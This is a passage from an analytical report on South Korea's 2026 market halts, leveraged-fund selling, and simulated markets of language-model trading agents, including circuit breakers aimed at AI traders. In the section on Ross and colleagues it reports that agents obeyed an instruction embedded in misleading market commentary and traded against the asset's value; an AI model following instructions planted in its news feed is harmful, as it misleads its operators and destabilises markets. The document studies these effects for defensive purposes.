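The estimate for 28 July comes from the next day's figures. *코스피도 '서킷 브레이커'…5500선까지 밀려* (Lee, 2026) reported that the index had dropped to the 5,500s when trading stopped on 29 July. If that was a fall of about 8 per cent, the index must have closed between 6,000 and 6,100 on 28 July.

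### Did prices recover after the halts?

The index finished above its halt level on four of the seven days with a closing figure or estimate, and below it on the other three. The largest recovery was on 7 July, when it regained more than 3 per cent between the halt and the close reported in Edaily's *코스피 8% 급락에 서킷브레이커 발동…올해만 6번째* (2026). On 13 July it was still falling almost an hour after the halt began, and Edaily reported that it closed even lower. On 23 June the index had fallen 8.07 per cent when trading stopped, according to NewsTomato, and less than half an hour of trading remained after the reopening auction.

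One would expect such a mixed record if the halts made no difference, but also if they had prevented worse falls on some days. There are no similar days without a halt for comparison, because every fall of this size stops the market.

Next-day rebounds also became less reliable. In earlier years, a big rise often followed a halt, but by 20 July Edaily was reporting that this pattern had changed. The index recovered to 9,000 in the two days after the halt of 23 June, then lost much of that gain on 26 June, when trading stopped again (Kim, 2026, *하루 만에 상승폭 다시 반납한 코스피… 올해만 5번째 서킷브레이커*). Trading halted again on 28 and 29 July, and the index was at one point down more than 10 per cent on 29 July (EconoTimes, 2026, *Trading Curbs Hit South Korean Indexes as KOSPI Falls 5.6%*).

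Many of the falls had an obvious cause that a 20-minute halt could not remove. In mid-July the cause was fighting between the United States and Iran over the Strait of Hormuz. In late July investors doubted that technology companies' heavy spending on AI would pay off, and in November they feared that the Democrats' victory in the US midterm elections would slow the building of data centres. Eugene Fama's objection that a halt only delays a justified fall therefore has some merit. According to Financial News' *66개종목 연중 최저가·코스피 이틀간 11% 폭락…숫자로 본 증시급락(종합)* (2026), the total value of KOSPI shares fell by 44 per cent between 22 June and 6 November. Much of that fall may have reflected a lasting change in what investors thought the companies were worth.

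On 6 November the index opened 2.2 per cent down and reached the threshold within about two and a half minutes. US shares had fallen sharply overnight, so many investors would have wanted to sell at the open anyway, though some may also have been rushing to sell before the halt. By 9:48 am, foreign investors had sold a net total of about 250 billion won in shares, while Korean institutions and individuals were net buyers. The later recovery therefore probably depended on investors who disagreed with the sellers, as the recovery from the 2010 flash crash had.

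### Why the threshold was so easy to reach

Samsung Electronics and SK hynix, which both make memory chips, accounted for 57 per cent of the KOSPI's total value on 25 June. With that weighting, a 14 per cent fall in both would lower the index by 8 per cent (0.57 × 14) even if no other share moved, and the resulting halt would stop trading in about 900 shares.

By 6 November the two companies' weighting had dropped to about 46 per cent, so both would have had to fall by more than 17 per cent to do this alone. Selling that day was widespread, with 760 KOSPI shares falling and 131 rising. Still, when an index is this concentrated, a market-wide threshold partly measures the share prices of two companies.

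The market had also become much more volatile, which made a fixed threshold far easier to reach. The formula used earlier for China, which assumes that prices move randomly, gives a rough estimate of the effect. The index would touch an 8 per cent loss on about one day in 16,000 if daily volatility were 2 per cent, and on about one day in 22 if it were 4 per cent. Large falls are more common in real markets than the formula assumes, but doubling volatility would still produce far more than twice as many halts. The number of halts in 2026 is therefore not evidence that the rule caused panic.

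On 15 October, trading on the KOSDAQ halted at 12:23 pm, about 15 minutes before the KOSPI, according to NewsTomato. The first halt might have alarmed traders in the larger KOSPI market or led them to sell there instead, which would be a volatility spillover. But both markets may have been falling for the same reason, and the order of the halts is consistent with either explanation.

### Pausing only the computer programs

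The Korea Exchange also has a narrower rule, called a sidecar, which suspends program trading. In program trading, computers send orders for many shares at once. According to the Korea Times' *Bourse operator activates sell-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026), the rule applies when futures on the KOSPI 200, an index of large companies, have been down at least 5 per cent for a minute. The suspension lasts five minutes, and everyone else can keep trading.

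The exchange had used KOSPI sidecars 62 times in 2026 by 25 November, compared with 60 times in the previous 24 years combined, according to Edaily. Sharp rises also trigger sidecars, so some of these probably came on days when prices rose.

Unlike a full halt, a sidecar pauses only program trading, so other buyers can still respond. On both 13 and 28 July the exchange used a sidecar first, but the index still fell far enough to trigger a full halt. On 6 November the sidecar came after the full halt, at 9:34 am, shortly after trading had resumed, according to Xinhua's *S. Korean stocks plunge over 8 pct amid tech sell-offs* (2026). Sidecars may still have helped on the many days when no full halt followed, although most falls of 5 per cent would stop short of 8 per cent without any help.

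### Why leveraged funds must sell after a fall

A leveraged exchange-traded fund aims to deliver a multiple of an index's daily return. A twofold fund should gain 2 per cent on a day when the index rises 1 per cent, and lose 2 per cent when it falls 1 per cent. To do this, the fund uses futures or borrowed money to hold investments worth twice its own assets.

The fund has to restore this ratio every day. Suppose a twofold fund has assets of 100 and so holds shares worth 200. If the index falls 8 per cent, the shares lose 16, which reduces the holding to 184 and the fund's own assets to 84. Twice 84 is 168, so the fund must sell shares worth 16.

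The same steps work for any fund. Call its assets A, its leverage L and the index return r. After the move, the fund has assets of A(1 + Lr) and holds LA(1 + r) of shares, but it should hold L times its new assets. The difference is what it must trade:

Trade = LA(1 + Lr) − LA(1 + r) = A·L(L − 1)·r

A negative result means selling. Inverse funds, which gain when the index falls, have a negative L, but L(L − 1) is positive for them too, so they sell when the others do.

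| Fund with assets of 100 | L | L(L − 1) | Must sell after an 8 per cent fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 2 | 2 | 16 |
| Threefold | 3 | 6 | 48 |
| Inverse | −1 | 2 | 16 |
| Twofold inverse | −2 | 6 | 48 |

A halt does not remove this obligation. The funds promise a multiple of the whole day's return, so they usually trade near the close, and the amount they must sell depends on the closing price. A twofold fund tracking the KOSPI with assets of 100 would have had to sell about 20 on 23 June, when the index kept falling after the halt, but about 10 on 7 July, when it recovered. A halt can reduce the selling only if it leads to a higher closing price.

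The sales can also make the fall worse. Suppose that for every 1 per cent the index falls, the funds' selling pushes it down by a further k per cent. That extra fall forces more selling, and so on. If the news alone would have lowered the index by 8 per cent, the total fall is

Total fall = 8 / (1 − k)

The index would fall 10.7 per cent with k at 0.25 and 16 per cent with k at 0.5. Since k grows in proportion to the funds' assets, doubling those assets could raise it from the first value to the second. k also depends on how many buyers are available, and a halt might increase that number by giving buyers time to arrive. These values of k are invented, and nobody has published a measured one for the Korean halts.

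Other traders can estimate how much the funds will sell. Some may sell first to buy back more cheaply, as traders did ahead of the portfolio insurers in 1987. But a predictable sale can also attract buyers, because they know that the fund is selling to follow its formula rather than because it has bad news. Investors can also offset some of the selling by putting new money into the funds. If they add 8 to the twofold fund after the 8 per cent fall, its assets rise from 84 to 92 and it no longer needs to sell.

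The Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026), published on 26 November, cites the recent volatility in South Korea as evidence that rebalancing by these funds "can amplify falls in equity prices". The committee said that spillovers to other markets had been limited, but that a more severe shock could lead investors with losses on shares to sell other assets, including government bonds. It did not quantify the funds' share of the selling. Foreign investors sold a net 29 trillion won of KOSPI shares in the month to 6 November, so the funds were not the only source of pressure.

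These leveraged funds are a real case of many actors following one rule. Twofold funds on the same index have to sell the same proportion of their assets on the same day, whoever manages them, so their effective number is close to one. They are not evidence about AI agents, because anyone can calculate what a leveraged fund will do after an 8 per cent fall, while agents running on one foundation model might sell, buy or do nothing, depending on the model and their instructions.

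### What officials changed, and when

The government's main responses came after trading had resumed. On 15 October the financial regulator called an emergency meeting for 2:30 pm, more than an hour after the KOSPI reopened. On 6 November the finance minister, Lee Hyoung-il, held a meeting at 10:30 am, about an hour after trading resumed that day.

The November response did change a rule that was forcing people to sell. Song (2026), in *증시 급락에 과도한 반대매매 막는다…“신용융자 담보비율 의무 3개월 면제”*, reports that the government suspended for three months brokers' duty to keep a minimum ratio between the value of a customer's shares and the loan used to buy them. Suppose the minimum is 140 per cent, and an investor has borrowed 100 and holds shares worth 150. An 8 per cent fall reduces the shares to 138, which is below the minimum. Under the normal rule, she must find more cash or the broker sells her shares,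 and a 20-minute halt gives her little extra time. With the duty suspended, the broker can wait, though it may still sell because waiting exposes it to a larger loss if prices keep falling.

Leveraged funds have no such exemption, because they must sell after a fall to deliver the return they promise. In July, the ruling party wanted to review single-stock leveraged products tied to Samsung and SK hynix, and the opposition wanted to abolish them, according to an Edaily headline. On 6 November, when SK hynix closed 10.4 per cent down, a twofold fund on that share with assets of 100 would have had to sell about 21.

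Lowering the permitted leverage would be milder than abolition. After an 8 per cent fall, a fund with leverage of 1.5 has to sell 6 for every 100 of assets, while a fund with leverage of 2 has to sell 16. Cutting leverage by a quarter would therefore cut forced selling by more than 60 per cent on every day the market falls, including days without a halt.

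## Language-model traders in simulated markets

Unlike a leveraged fund, a trading agent built on a language model has no fixed formula for how much to sell, so researchers put these agents in simulated markets and record what they do. The results look contradictory. In one study, AI traders that had read the same misleading commentary drove prices far from their true value. In another, AI traders copied each other less than human professionals did. In a third, thirty copies of one model gave different answers to the same question. Much of the disagreement comes from what the researchers gave the agents to work with, which also affects what a halt could achieve.

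### Splitting each order in two

Ross and colleagues wanted to know whether better models trade more alike. They split each order into a part that corrects mispricing and a remainder:

Order = λ × (true value − price) + remainder

Here λ is the number of shares an agent typically trades for each dollar of mispricing. Suppose a share is worth $120 but trades at $100, and an agent has a λ of 1.25. The corrective part of its order is 25 shares. If it buys 32, the other 7 might be a reaction to a rising price, a news story or spare cash.

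The remainder need not be a mistake, but like mistakes, remainders mostly cancel across many agents only if they are unrelated.

To measure the correlation, Ross and colleagues gave seven models 64 trading scenarios that varied in mispricing, recent price trend, volatility and analysts' views. Each model answered every scenario five times, and the researchers averaged the five orders. They then calculated how closely the remainders moved together for each of the 21 pairs of models.

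The more capable the two models in a pair were, the more their remainders correlated. This held for both measures of capability, a test of knowledge and reasoning and a public ranking of chatbots.

Sharing a provider made no significant difference, but this is weak evidence that it has no effect. The paper's appendix lists eight models, two from each of four providers, so any seven of them would include only three pairs from the same provider. A real effect could easily go unnoticed with so few pairs.

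The link with capability may also arise partly because better models understand the scenarios. The weakest models on the list are very small, and a model that misreads a scenario gives erratic answers that don't correlate with other models' answers. If analysts become more pessimistic and every competent model buys a little less, the remainders will correlate even though no model has made a mistake.

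Still, the correlation was large. A single model's remainder had a variance of 0.021, and averaging over any number of models could not reduce the variance below 0.010. This implies an average correlation of about 0.48, so the effective number of models can never exceed about two. Single orders would be somewhat less correlated, because these figures are based on averages of five answers, which remove some of the randomness.

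### When agreement helps and when it hurts

Ross and colleagues then built a market for one asset that ran for 100 rounds. The asset was worth $100 at first, $120 from round 33 and $90 from round 66. Some traders were copies of one language model, which saw recent prices, their own holdings and a slightly noisy estimate of the true value. The others were noise traders, which bought and sold at random. After each round the price moved in proportion to the net order:

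New price = old price + δ × (net order per trader)

The number δ is larger in a market with less liquidity. If every trader is a copy of the same model and the remainders are small, the net order per trader is λ times the mispricing, so each round removes a fraction δλ of the mispricing. With a λ of 1.25 and an invented δ of 0.2, that fraction is a quarter, so a $20 mispricing shrinks to $15 after one round and $11.25 after two.

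Noise traders do not push the price toward value. As AI traders replaced them, the average gap between price and value fell steadily for all three models tested. The gap averaged about $1.33 with Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, which traded most aggressively, and $2.10 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most cautious. Agreement among copies of a model helped here because they all pushed the price toward value.

In a second experiment, every agent also received eight pieces of market commentary each round. In the neutral version, the commentary was generic and conflicting. In the misleading version, all eight pieces claimed that the estimate of the asset's value was 25 to 30 per cent too high and told the agents to trade on a lower figure. If the asset is worth $120 and trades at $100, an agent that believes the commentary will value it at about $92 to $96 and sell when it should buy.

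With only AI traders and misleading commentary, the average pricing error was five to seven times what it was with only noise traders.

| Model | Orders in the right direction, neutral commentary | Orders in the right direction, misleading commentary |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100 per cent | 68 per cent |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 per cent | 54 per cent |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 per cent | 42 per cent |

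Sonnet, the most capable of the three, did worst. But the commentary contained an instruction as well as a false claim, so some of these losses may have come more from following the instruction than from poor judgement. Developers could train or prompt a model to ignore instructions that arrive in its news feed.

The experiment also cannot separate the effect of sharing a model from the effect of sharing a feed, because the agents in each market shared both. Ross and colleagues give a way to think about the difference by dividing the remainder into a part that comes from the model, a part that comes from circumstances all agents share, and a part that is individual. If, for example, these account for 30, 20 and 50 per cent of its variance, two copies of one model would have a correlation of 0.5, and two different models 0.2. A very large population of copies would then have an effective number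 of two, compared with five if every agent used a different model.

Using different models therefore helps, but agents still share the same circumstances, and a misleading feed makes the effect of those circumstances much larger. Ross and colleagues found that, even without a misleading feed, the main shared circumstance in their market was that all agents started with identical portfolios, so they ran out of cash or shares at about the same time whichever model they used.

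### AI traders that ignored the crowd

In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee (2025) tested whether language models copy other traders. They repeated an experiment that Cipriani and Guarino had run with 32 finance professionals in London, replacing the people with four language models.

In the experiment, an asset is worth either 0 or 100. Each of eight traders receives a private hint about its value, and the hint is right 70 per cent of the time. They trade one at a time, everyone sees the earlier trades, and the price moves after each trade.

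In the first version, the price fully reflects what earlier trades reveal, so traders do best by following their own hints. For example, if the price is 70 after one purchase, a second trader with a good hint should value the asset at about 84 and buy, while one with a bad hint should value it at 50 and sell. In the second version, the price reacts too slowly. After several purchases the asset may still be underpriced, so buying can make sense even with a bad hint.

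| Share of decisions (per cent) | Professionals, first version | AI, first version | Professionals, second version | AI, second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the hint, good or bad | 46 | 61 | 51 | 97 |
| Follow one hint, do nothing on the other | 20 | 29 | 20 | 3 |
| Make the same trade whatever the hint | 19 | 9 | 12 | 0 |
| Do nothing whatever the hint | 12 | 0 | 17 | 0 |

When AI traders made the same trade whatever the hint, they always traded against the crowd. In their written reasoning, they often valued the asset from the hint alone, at 70 after a good hint or 30 after a bad one, and ignored what other traders had done. So when a run of sales had pushed the price down to 15.52, some bought despite a bad hint because they valued the asset at 30. They overlooked the sales as evidence that the asset was worthless.

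The AI traders avoided herding partly because they made a mistake, often the same one. In the second version, following the crowd would have been the best choice in 37 per cent of decisions, but they never followed it. When Hansen and Lee told them whenever copying would pay, they copied in 47 per cent of decisions and their average earnings roughly quadrupled, so a firm that tunes its agents for profit might bring herding back.

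Changing the colours of the hints had a more alarming effect. The original hints were white for good and blue for bad. When Hansen and Lee used red for good and green for bad, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got every decision backwards, even though the instructions explained the colours. Its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, behaved much as it had with the original colours. This correlated failure was confined to one version of one model, so a kill switch aimed at that version could stop it.

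### Thirty copies with different beliefs

Some decisions depend on guessing what everyone else will do. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper, studied one of these. Fifty investors each own a share in a fund, and 30 of them must choose between redeeming it for 1 now and staying. The fund has to sell assets worth 1.25 for every 1 it pays out, and those who stay bear the loss:

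Payoff from staying = 2θ × (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W)

W is the number who redeem, and θ, between 0 and 1, measures how well the fund's investments are doing. Below a θ of 0.5 everyone should redeem, and above about 0.77 everyone should stay. In between, the best choice depends on the others. This is the payoff when θ is 0.6:

| Investors who redeem | Payoff from staying | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
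| 0 | 1.20 | Stay |
| 10 | 1.13 | Stay |
| 20 | 1.00 | Either |
| 29 | 0.79 | Redeem |

Anand and colleagues compared two kinds of AI investor. The first, a simple program called a Q-learner, starts with no knowledge and keeps a running score for each choice. After each round, it calculates the new score as 0.9 times the old one plus 0.1 times the payoff. These programs trained for 500,000 rounds and learned to redeem together when θ was below about 0.56 and to stay invested together when it was above that.

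The researchers then made the fund risky. It paid its full return with probability θ and otherwise nothing, which left the average payoff unchanged. The Q-learners then redeemed far too often. Suppose θ is 0.8 and everyone stays, so the average payoff is 1.6. Five defaults in a row would lower a program's score for staying from 1.6 to 0.94, below the certain 1 from redeeming, and the program would switch to redeeming. Because it experiments less as training goes on, it may never learn that staying was better. Each program that redeems also lowers the payoff for the rest.

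The second kind of investor was a language model, DeepSeek-R1. Each of the 30 investors was a separate copy with the same prompt, and the researchers set the model's randomness to zero. The risk of default barely affected these investors. When θ was very low or very high, all 30 made the same correct choice, but in the middle range they split. Some predicted that the others would stay, some predicted that they would redeem, and some treated the two as equally likely. They had correctly calculated how many redemptions would make staying a bad choice, and differed only in their predictions about the others. Tiny numerical differences between the runs were apparently enough to change a copy's prediction.

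Copies of one model can therefore act differently when a decision is finely balanced. But a frightening headline may make one option look clearly better, and the copies could then agree as completely as they did at the extremes.

Once each of the 30 copies had a slightly different private estimate of θ, they all reasoned in the same way, deciding to redeem if their estimate fell below a certain level. Their decisions could still differ because their estimates did. In one round with θ at 0.55, 16 redeemed and 14 stayed.

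### Why the studies disagree

| Study | What the agents decided | What they had in common | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ross and colleagues | How many shares to trade | Model and commentary | Correlation of remainders, pricing error |
| Hansen and Lee | Buy, sell or do nothing | Model and trading history, but not hints | How often agents ignored their own hint |
| Anand and colleagues | Redeem or stay | Model and prompt | Share redeeming, beliefs about others |

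Herding means copying other traders, while correlation only requires that traders act alike. A thousand agents that never look at one another could all sell on the same false report. They would count as highly independent by Hansen and Lee's measure but as almost a single trader by Ross and colleagues' measure, so both sets of results could be true of the same model.

Prompts also affect how language-model traders behave. Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, ran markets with 14 different models and an asset whose true value never changed. Prompts that discouraged certain biases made price bubbles smaller, and prompts that encouraged them made bubbles larger. Their agents also based their forecasts heavily on recent prices, whereas most of Hansen and Lee's agents ignored past trades. Anand and colleagues found that fewer investors redeemed when the prompt described the same choice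 without mentioning a fund. Results about a model therefore depend partly on its prompt, which an operator could rewrite during a halt.

The studies also used different models, some of them small or several generations old. If more capable models are more alike, results from the older models may understate how alike newer agents would be.

A correlation measured in calm markets may also understate how alike agents will behave in a crisis. *Representation Homogeneity and Systemic Instability in AI-Dominated Financial Markets* (Qiu and Han, 2026) considers programs that reduce market data to features and weigh those features to make a forecast. Two programs might both track recent prices and volatility but weigh them differently, so their forecasts differ on most days. If trouble first appears in something neither tracks, such as a bank's funding, both will miss it. Qiu and Han show mathematically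 that similar features reduce the maximum difference between two forecasts, but this does not prove that the forecasts converge in a crisis. Their draft describes simulations to test this and reports no results. The agents are numerical forecasters, so the findings might not apply to language models.

BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), a collaboration with the Bank of England and the Deutsche Bundesbank, will compare language models with rule-based programs as portfolio managers in a simulated market. Its aims include finding the causes of correlated behaviour and exploring interventions, according to a BIS poster. As of June 2026, the project was under way and BIS had announced no findings.

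### Simulated markets with a halt

None of the simulations by Ross and colleagues, Hansen and Lee, or Anand and colleagues included a trading halt. Anand and colleagues still recommend circuit breakers. Hansen and Lee expect them to work better when traders copy each other without good reason than when they have one, as in a run on an insolvent bank.

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) did simulate a halt, as did a study of AI investment advice described in the next section. Wang and Saxena first asked three language models what they would do with 300 shares in a company. When the prompt included an unsourced report that the company was under investigation, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash sold every time, and GPT-5.6 Luna sold 77 per cent of the time. When the models sold, they nearly always sold all 300 shares.

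The researchers then used these answers to control agents trading a share worth $100. Each agent made a decision every four minutes, and other traders bought whenever the price fell below $100. The false report caused the price to fall by at least 5 per cent in 92 per cent of runs with 200 DeepSeek agents, and in every run with 300 or more.

Wang and Saxena tested a version of the US single-stock pause, with a limit 5 per cent below the average price of the last five minutes. They also tested a freeze that stopped only the AI agents for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall within a minute. The table shows the average largest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents, first after the false report and then after a large sale by someone else.

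| Control | Fall after the false report | Fall after the outside sale |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 per cent | 17.3 per cent |
| Exchange pause | 8.2 per cent | 12.9 per cent |
| Freeze on AI agents | 1.1 per cent | 9.2 per cent |
| No AI agents in the market | 0.1 per cent | 9.2 per cent |

The exchange pause did not start in any of the 300 runs with a false report, across all three models. The agents' orders arrived over four minutes, so the average price fell along with the current price. If a price drops steadily from $100 to $92 in four minutes, its average over the last five minutes is $96.80. The lower limit is then $91.96, four cents below the current price.

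In the outside sale, the pause started about twice per run and reduced the damage, but the agents' orders stayed pending until trading resumed. The freeze worked better because it removed the agents that behaved alike and let everyone else keep trading, much as South Korea's sidecar pauses only program trading. The drawback was that the freeze also stopped agents when there was no shock. In an hour without one, it stopped 400 DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times.

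The freeze was more likely to work in this market because the other traders knew that the share was worth $100 and never pulled out. In May 2010, by contrast, many of the firms that normally bought shares withdrew.

Crashes depended on when the agents decided as well as on whether they agreed. When the agents decided at intervals of one to ten minutes, the false report crashed the market in 13 per cent of runs with 400 agents, down from 100 per cent. Mixing the three models reduced crashes much less, because all three sold in response to this report. A market of Luna agents never crashed when the hoax was a fake news-agency tweet, which Luna distrusted.

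A badly designed safeguard could be worse than none. When each agent had to sell after losing 3 per cent, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 tests, because each sale pushed other agents past their own limits. A limit that stopped agents from trading without forcing them to sell avoided this.

### What a halt might do in the Ross market

Ross and colleagues did not test the following case, so its result is an inference. Suppose the asset's value has just risen from $100 to $120, but misleading commentary, more extreme than in their experiment, has convinced every agent that the asset is worth only $87. The price starts at $100 and, as in the earlier example, moves a quarter of the way to the agents' valuation each round. It falls to $96.75, then $94.31, then about $92.50, at which point a circuit breaker set at 7 per cent would stop trading.

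If the commentary is the same when the market reopens, the agents have no reason to change their minds. They will resume selling, and the price will keep falling towards $87. No one else in this market has an opinion about what the asset is worth, so the pause cannot attract bargain hunters either. Adding bargain hunters, as Wang and Saxena did, could make even a halt without a correction more useful.

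Suppose a correction arrives during the pause and some agents accept it. If each agent's order size is the same multiple of the gap between its valuation and the price, and no agent runs out of cash or shares, the price settles at the average of the agents' valuations, where purchases and sales cancel.

| Agents that accept the correction | Price settles at |
|---|---|
| None | $87.00 |
| A quarter | $95.25 |
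| Half | $103.50 |
| All | $120.00 |

The price would rise on reopening if just over a sixth of the agents accepted the correction. Copies of one model might well all accept it or all reject it, so the outcome could be at either end of the table.

In Ross and colleagues' results, agents that read neutral commentary always traded in the right direction, which gives some reason for optimism. But removing a false story is easier than correcting it. An agent that remembers eight misleading reports would have to weigh them against one correction, and nobody has tested how these agents would do that.

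The correction might also work without a halt, since the agents would change direction as soon as they read it. In this example, if the correction took two more rounds to arrive and trading never stopped, the price would fall to about $90. The halt would prevent only about $2.40 of that fall, plus any losses the agents would have taken by selling in those two rounds. It would prevent more if the market had less liquidity or the breaker acted sooner. To measure the benefit properly, researchers would need to run the market with and without a halt, and with and without a correction, in all four combinations.

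## A simulated breaker for AI investment advice

Kohli simulated a market in which AI agents manage the savings of thousands of clients, and ran it with and without a breaker on the agents' trading, a comparison that is rarely possible in real crashes. The simulation also separated the AI models that form the agents' opinions from the automatic rules that control their risk. Market-wide selling came mostly from the rules, and spreading clients across more model providers did not reduce it.

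The agents are equations rather than language models, so these results depend heavily on how Kohli assumed AI advisers would behave.

### How the agents decide

The market has 20 shares and advances one day at a time. An agent's opinion of a share combines a view common to all AI models, a view specific to its provider, the client's personal circumstances and the share's recent returns. Leaving aside recent returns, personal circumstances account for 40 per cent of the variation in opinions and the models for 60 per cent. Kohli assumes that 48 per cent of the variation due to the models is common to every provider, using a figure from Ross and colleagues.

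Two clients of the same provider therefore have opinions with a correlation of 0.6, and two clients of different providers 0.6 × 0.48, or 0.29. At present consumer market shares, two randomly chosen clients have a 66 per cent chance of using the same provider. The average correlation is then

(0.66 × 0.6) + (0.34 × 0.29) ≈ 0.49

The effective number of agents cannot exceed 1/0.49, or about 2.0, however many clients there are. Even if every client used a different provider, the limit would rise only to about 3.5.

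Each client normally keeps between 30 and 90 per cent of their savings in shares, and the agent shifts some of that money towards the shares it prefers. It updates these preferences only when the client talks to it. The client has a 10 per cent chance of doing so after a day when the market hasn't moved, and a 40 per cent chance after a move twice the usual size.

The agents run risk checks every day for every client. Half the agents have a volatility target. If a client's target is 12 per cent a year and the portfolio's estimated volatility rises to 24 per cent, the agent sells half the client's shares. Thirty per cent of agents have a loss rule, which halves the holding once the portfolio falls 15 per cent from its peak. The agents make these sales within a day.

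The sales then move prices:

Price fall = daily volatility × √(unabsorbed sales ÷ normal daily trading volume)

If daily volatility is 2 per cent and agents sell a quarter of a day's normal volume, the price falls 1 per cent. Selling four times as much only doubles the fall. The market absorbs 5 per cent of the remaining sales each day. The fall also raises estimated volatility and clients' losses, which can lead more agents to sell.

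### Why more providers did not reduce market-wide falls

Kohli's main measure is how far the agents' own trading pushes the whole market down over five days, taking the fall that only 1 per cent of five-day periods exceed. This tail loss was 0.62 per cent when agents managed 1 per cent of the market, 1.41 per cent when they managed 5 per cent, and 2.16 per cent when they managed 15 per cent.

For comparison, Kohli gave the same opinions to an older kind of automated adviser, which reviews each client about once a month, with different clients on different days. Tail losses were 1.47 to 1.90 times larger with the AI agents. These estimates are imprecise. With agents managing 5 per cent of the market, the ratio was 1.82 with a margin of error of 0.79, so the true difference could be very small.

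Tail losses did not rise when more clients used the same provider. Among agents with strong opinions, tail losses were 1.44 per cent with a single provider and 2.05 per cent with fully independent opinions. Most opinions in the model are about which shares to prefer, so agents buy some shares and sell others, with little effect on the market as a whole.

Sharing a model could even help, because the price formula uses a square root. Suppose two shares each have daily volatility of 2 per cent, and the risk checks make agents sell a fifth of a day's volume of each. If there are no unabsorbed orders beforehand, both shares fall 0.89 per cent. Now suppose a shared opinion has already led agents to buy half a day's volume of one share and sell half a day's volume of the other. The same risk-driven sales then lower the average price by only 0.29 per cent, because they cancel purchases in one share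 and add to an already large sale in the other, where extra selling moves the price less. If falls were proportional to sales, the shared opinion would make no difference. When Kohli tried a proportional formula, the apparent benefit of concentration mostly disappeared, but concentration still did not increase tail losses.

A shared mistake about the whole market is different. Kohli made some agents too pessimistic for five days, as a false story or a compromised data feed might, and compared the result with the same market without the mistake.

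| Agents that receive the misleading information | Share of all agents | Largest fall it causes |
|---|---|---|
| Clients of the biggest consumer provider | 80 per cent | 1.05 per cent |
| Clients of the biggest business provider | 40 per cent | 0.67 per cent |
| Clients of one of ten equal providers | 10 per cent | 0.19 per cent |
| Everyone, at consumer market shares | 100 per cent | 1.22 per cent |

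Using more providers limits the damage from a fault at any one of them, but it also means more providers could have a fault. It doesn't protect against a false story that reaches everyone. The claim that concentration doesn't cause market-wide selling therefore applies to ordinary differences of opinion, and would fail if real models often made the same mistake about shares in general.

Kohli also concludes that shared opinions cause crowding, in which many clients buy or sell the same few shares. Stronger opinions increased extreme moves in individual shares, measured relative to the market, from 3.27 to 4.45 per cent, while extreme losses across the whole market hardly changed. Switching to ten equal providers reduced the extreme share moves by only 5 per cent among agents with strong opinions, with a margin of error of 3 points, and had no clear effect among the others. Giving more weight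 to clients' personal circumstances reduced the moves by 10 to 15 per cent, so there is better evidence for personalising advice than for using more providers.

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, argue mathematically that the danger from a shared foundation model lies in the whole population of agents rather than in any one firm. According to Kohli, they conclude that diversification cannot remove this risk and that it has to be prevented in advance. Kohli agrees that prevention is needed but would apply it to the automatic rules as well as the choice of model.

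### What the breaker contributed

Kohli's "participation breaker" limits how much the AI agents can trade in a day, while everyone else trades as usual. In the main version, it triggers when the agents' combined orders exceed 20 per cent of the market's normal daily volume, and then limits them to 10 per cent. If the agents want to sell 30 per cent of a normal day's volume, they can sell only a third of that, and agents whose targets have not changed will try again the next day.

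The size of the orders triggers the breaker, so it can act before the price falls far. This might avoid the problem in Wang and Saxena's simulation, where the exchange's pause never started after a false report because its reference price was falling too.

Kohli compared the breaker with other measures, using the same clients, opinions and underlying share returns each time.

| Measure | Change in tail loss | Days when the breaker limits trading |
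|---|---|---|
| Ten equal providers | No measurable change | No breaker |
| Spreading each trade over five days | −24 per cent | No breaker |
| Varying the risk settings | −52 per cent | No breaker |
| Loose breaker: starts at 30 per cent, limits to 15 | −27 per cent | 10 per cent |
| Main breaker: starts at 20 per cent, limits to 10 | −35 per cent | 15 per cent |
| Strict breaker: starts at 10 per cent, limits to 5 | −59 per cent | 54 per cent |
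| Spread trades, varied settings and main breaker | −63 per cent | 0.7 per cent |

The strict breaker cut losses almost as much as the combination, but it was active on more than half of all days, so it was closer to a permanent restriction than an emergency stop.

Kohli does not report what spread trades and varied settings achieved together without the breaker. If their separate effects multiply, they would leave 0.76 × 0.48, or 36 per cent, of the original tail loss, a cut of 64 per cent. The breaker may therefore have added almost nothing to the 63 per cent cut, although it could still help on the rare days when the other measures fail.

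The agents do not change their decisions while the breaker is active. The breaker helps because it gives the market a little more time to absorb the sales, and because smaller daily falls push fewer agents into selling. It may also delay some sales beyond the five days over which Kohli measures losses, which would make it look more effective than it is. Such delays cannot explain the whole benefit of the combination, because Kohli also replayed seven historical crises and measured the largest fall the agents caused at any point. The combination reduced that fall by an average of 62 per cent.

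In the replay of 2020, agents managing 10 per cent of the market made the crash 8.6 percentage points deeper. The combination reduced this to 2.5 points, but with a margin of error of 2.6 points. In the replay of the 2008 crisis, the agents did not make the final low worse, because they sold early and began buying again before the market reached it.

The best remedy depended on the rule that caused the selling. When every agent had a volatility target, varying the settings cut tail losses by 65 per cent, while spreading trades over time cut them by only 19 per cent, because most of the volatility that triggers the targets comes from the market itself and slower selling cannot change that. When every agent had a loss rule, spreading trades cut tail losses by 34 per cent. Varying the settings had no clear effect, because some clients hold more shares than others and so already reach their loss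 limits at different times.

### A warning signal without client records

To operate the breaker, someone has to know how much all the agents are trading in total, and no single platform can see that. The platforms could let a supervisor calculate the total without revealing their own figures. Suppose three platforms have net sales of 50, 30 and 20. They agree on secret numbers that add up to zero, such as 7, −12 and 5, and each adds one of them to its own figure. The supervisor receives 57, 18 and 25, which add up to the true total of 100.

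The platforms would also add random noise, so nobody could tell from the total whether a particular client had traded. In Kohli's tests with a million clients, the noise made almost no difference to the breaker. With 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting, the noise triggered the breaker on 23 more days in every hundred.

The totals also reveal the effective number of agents. If each agent's typical order counts as 1, the formula is

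Effective number = (number of agents)² ÷ average of (combined order)²

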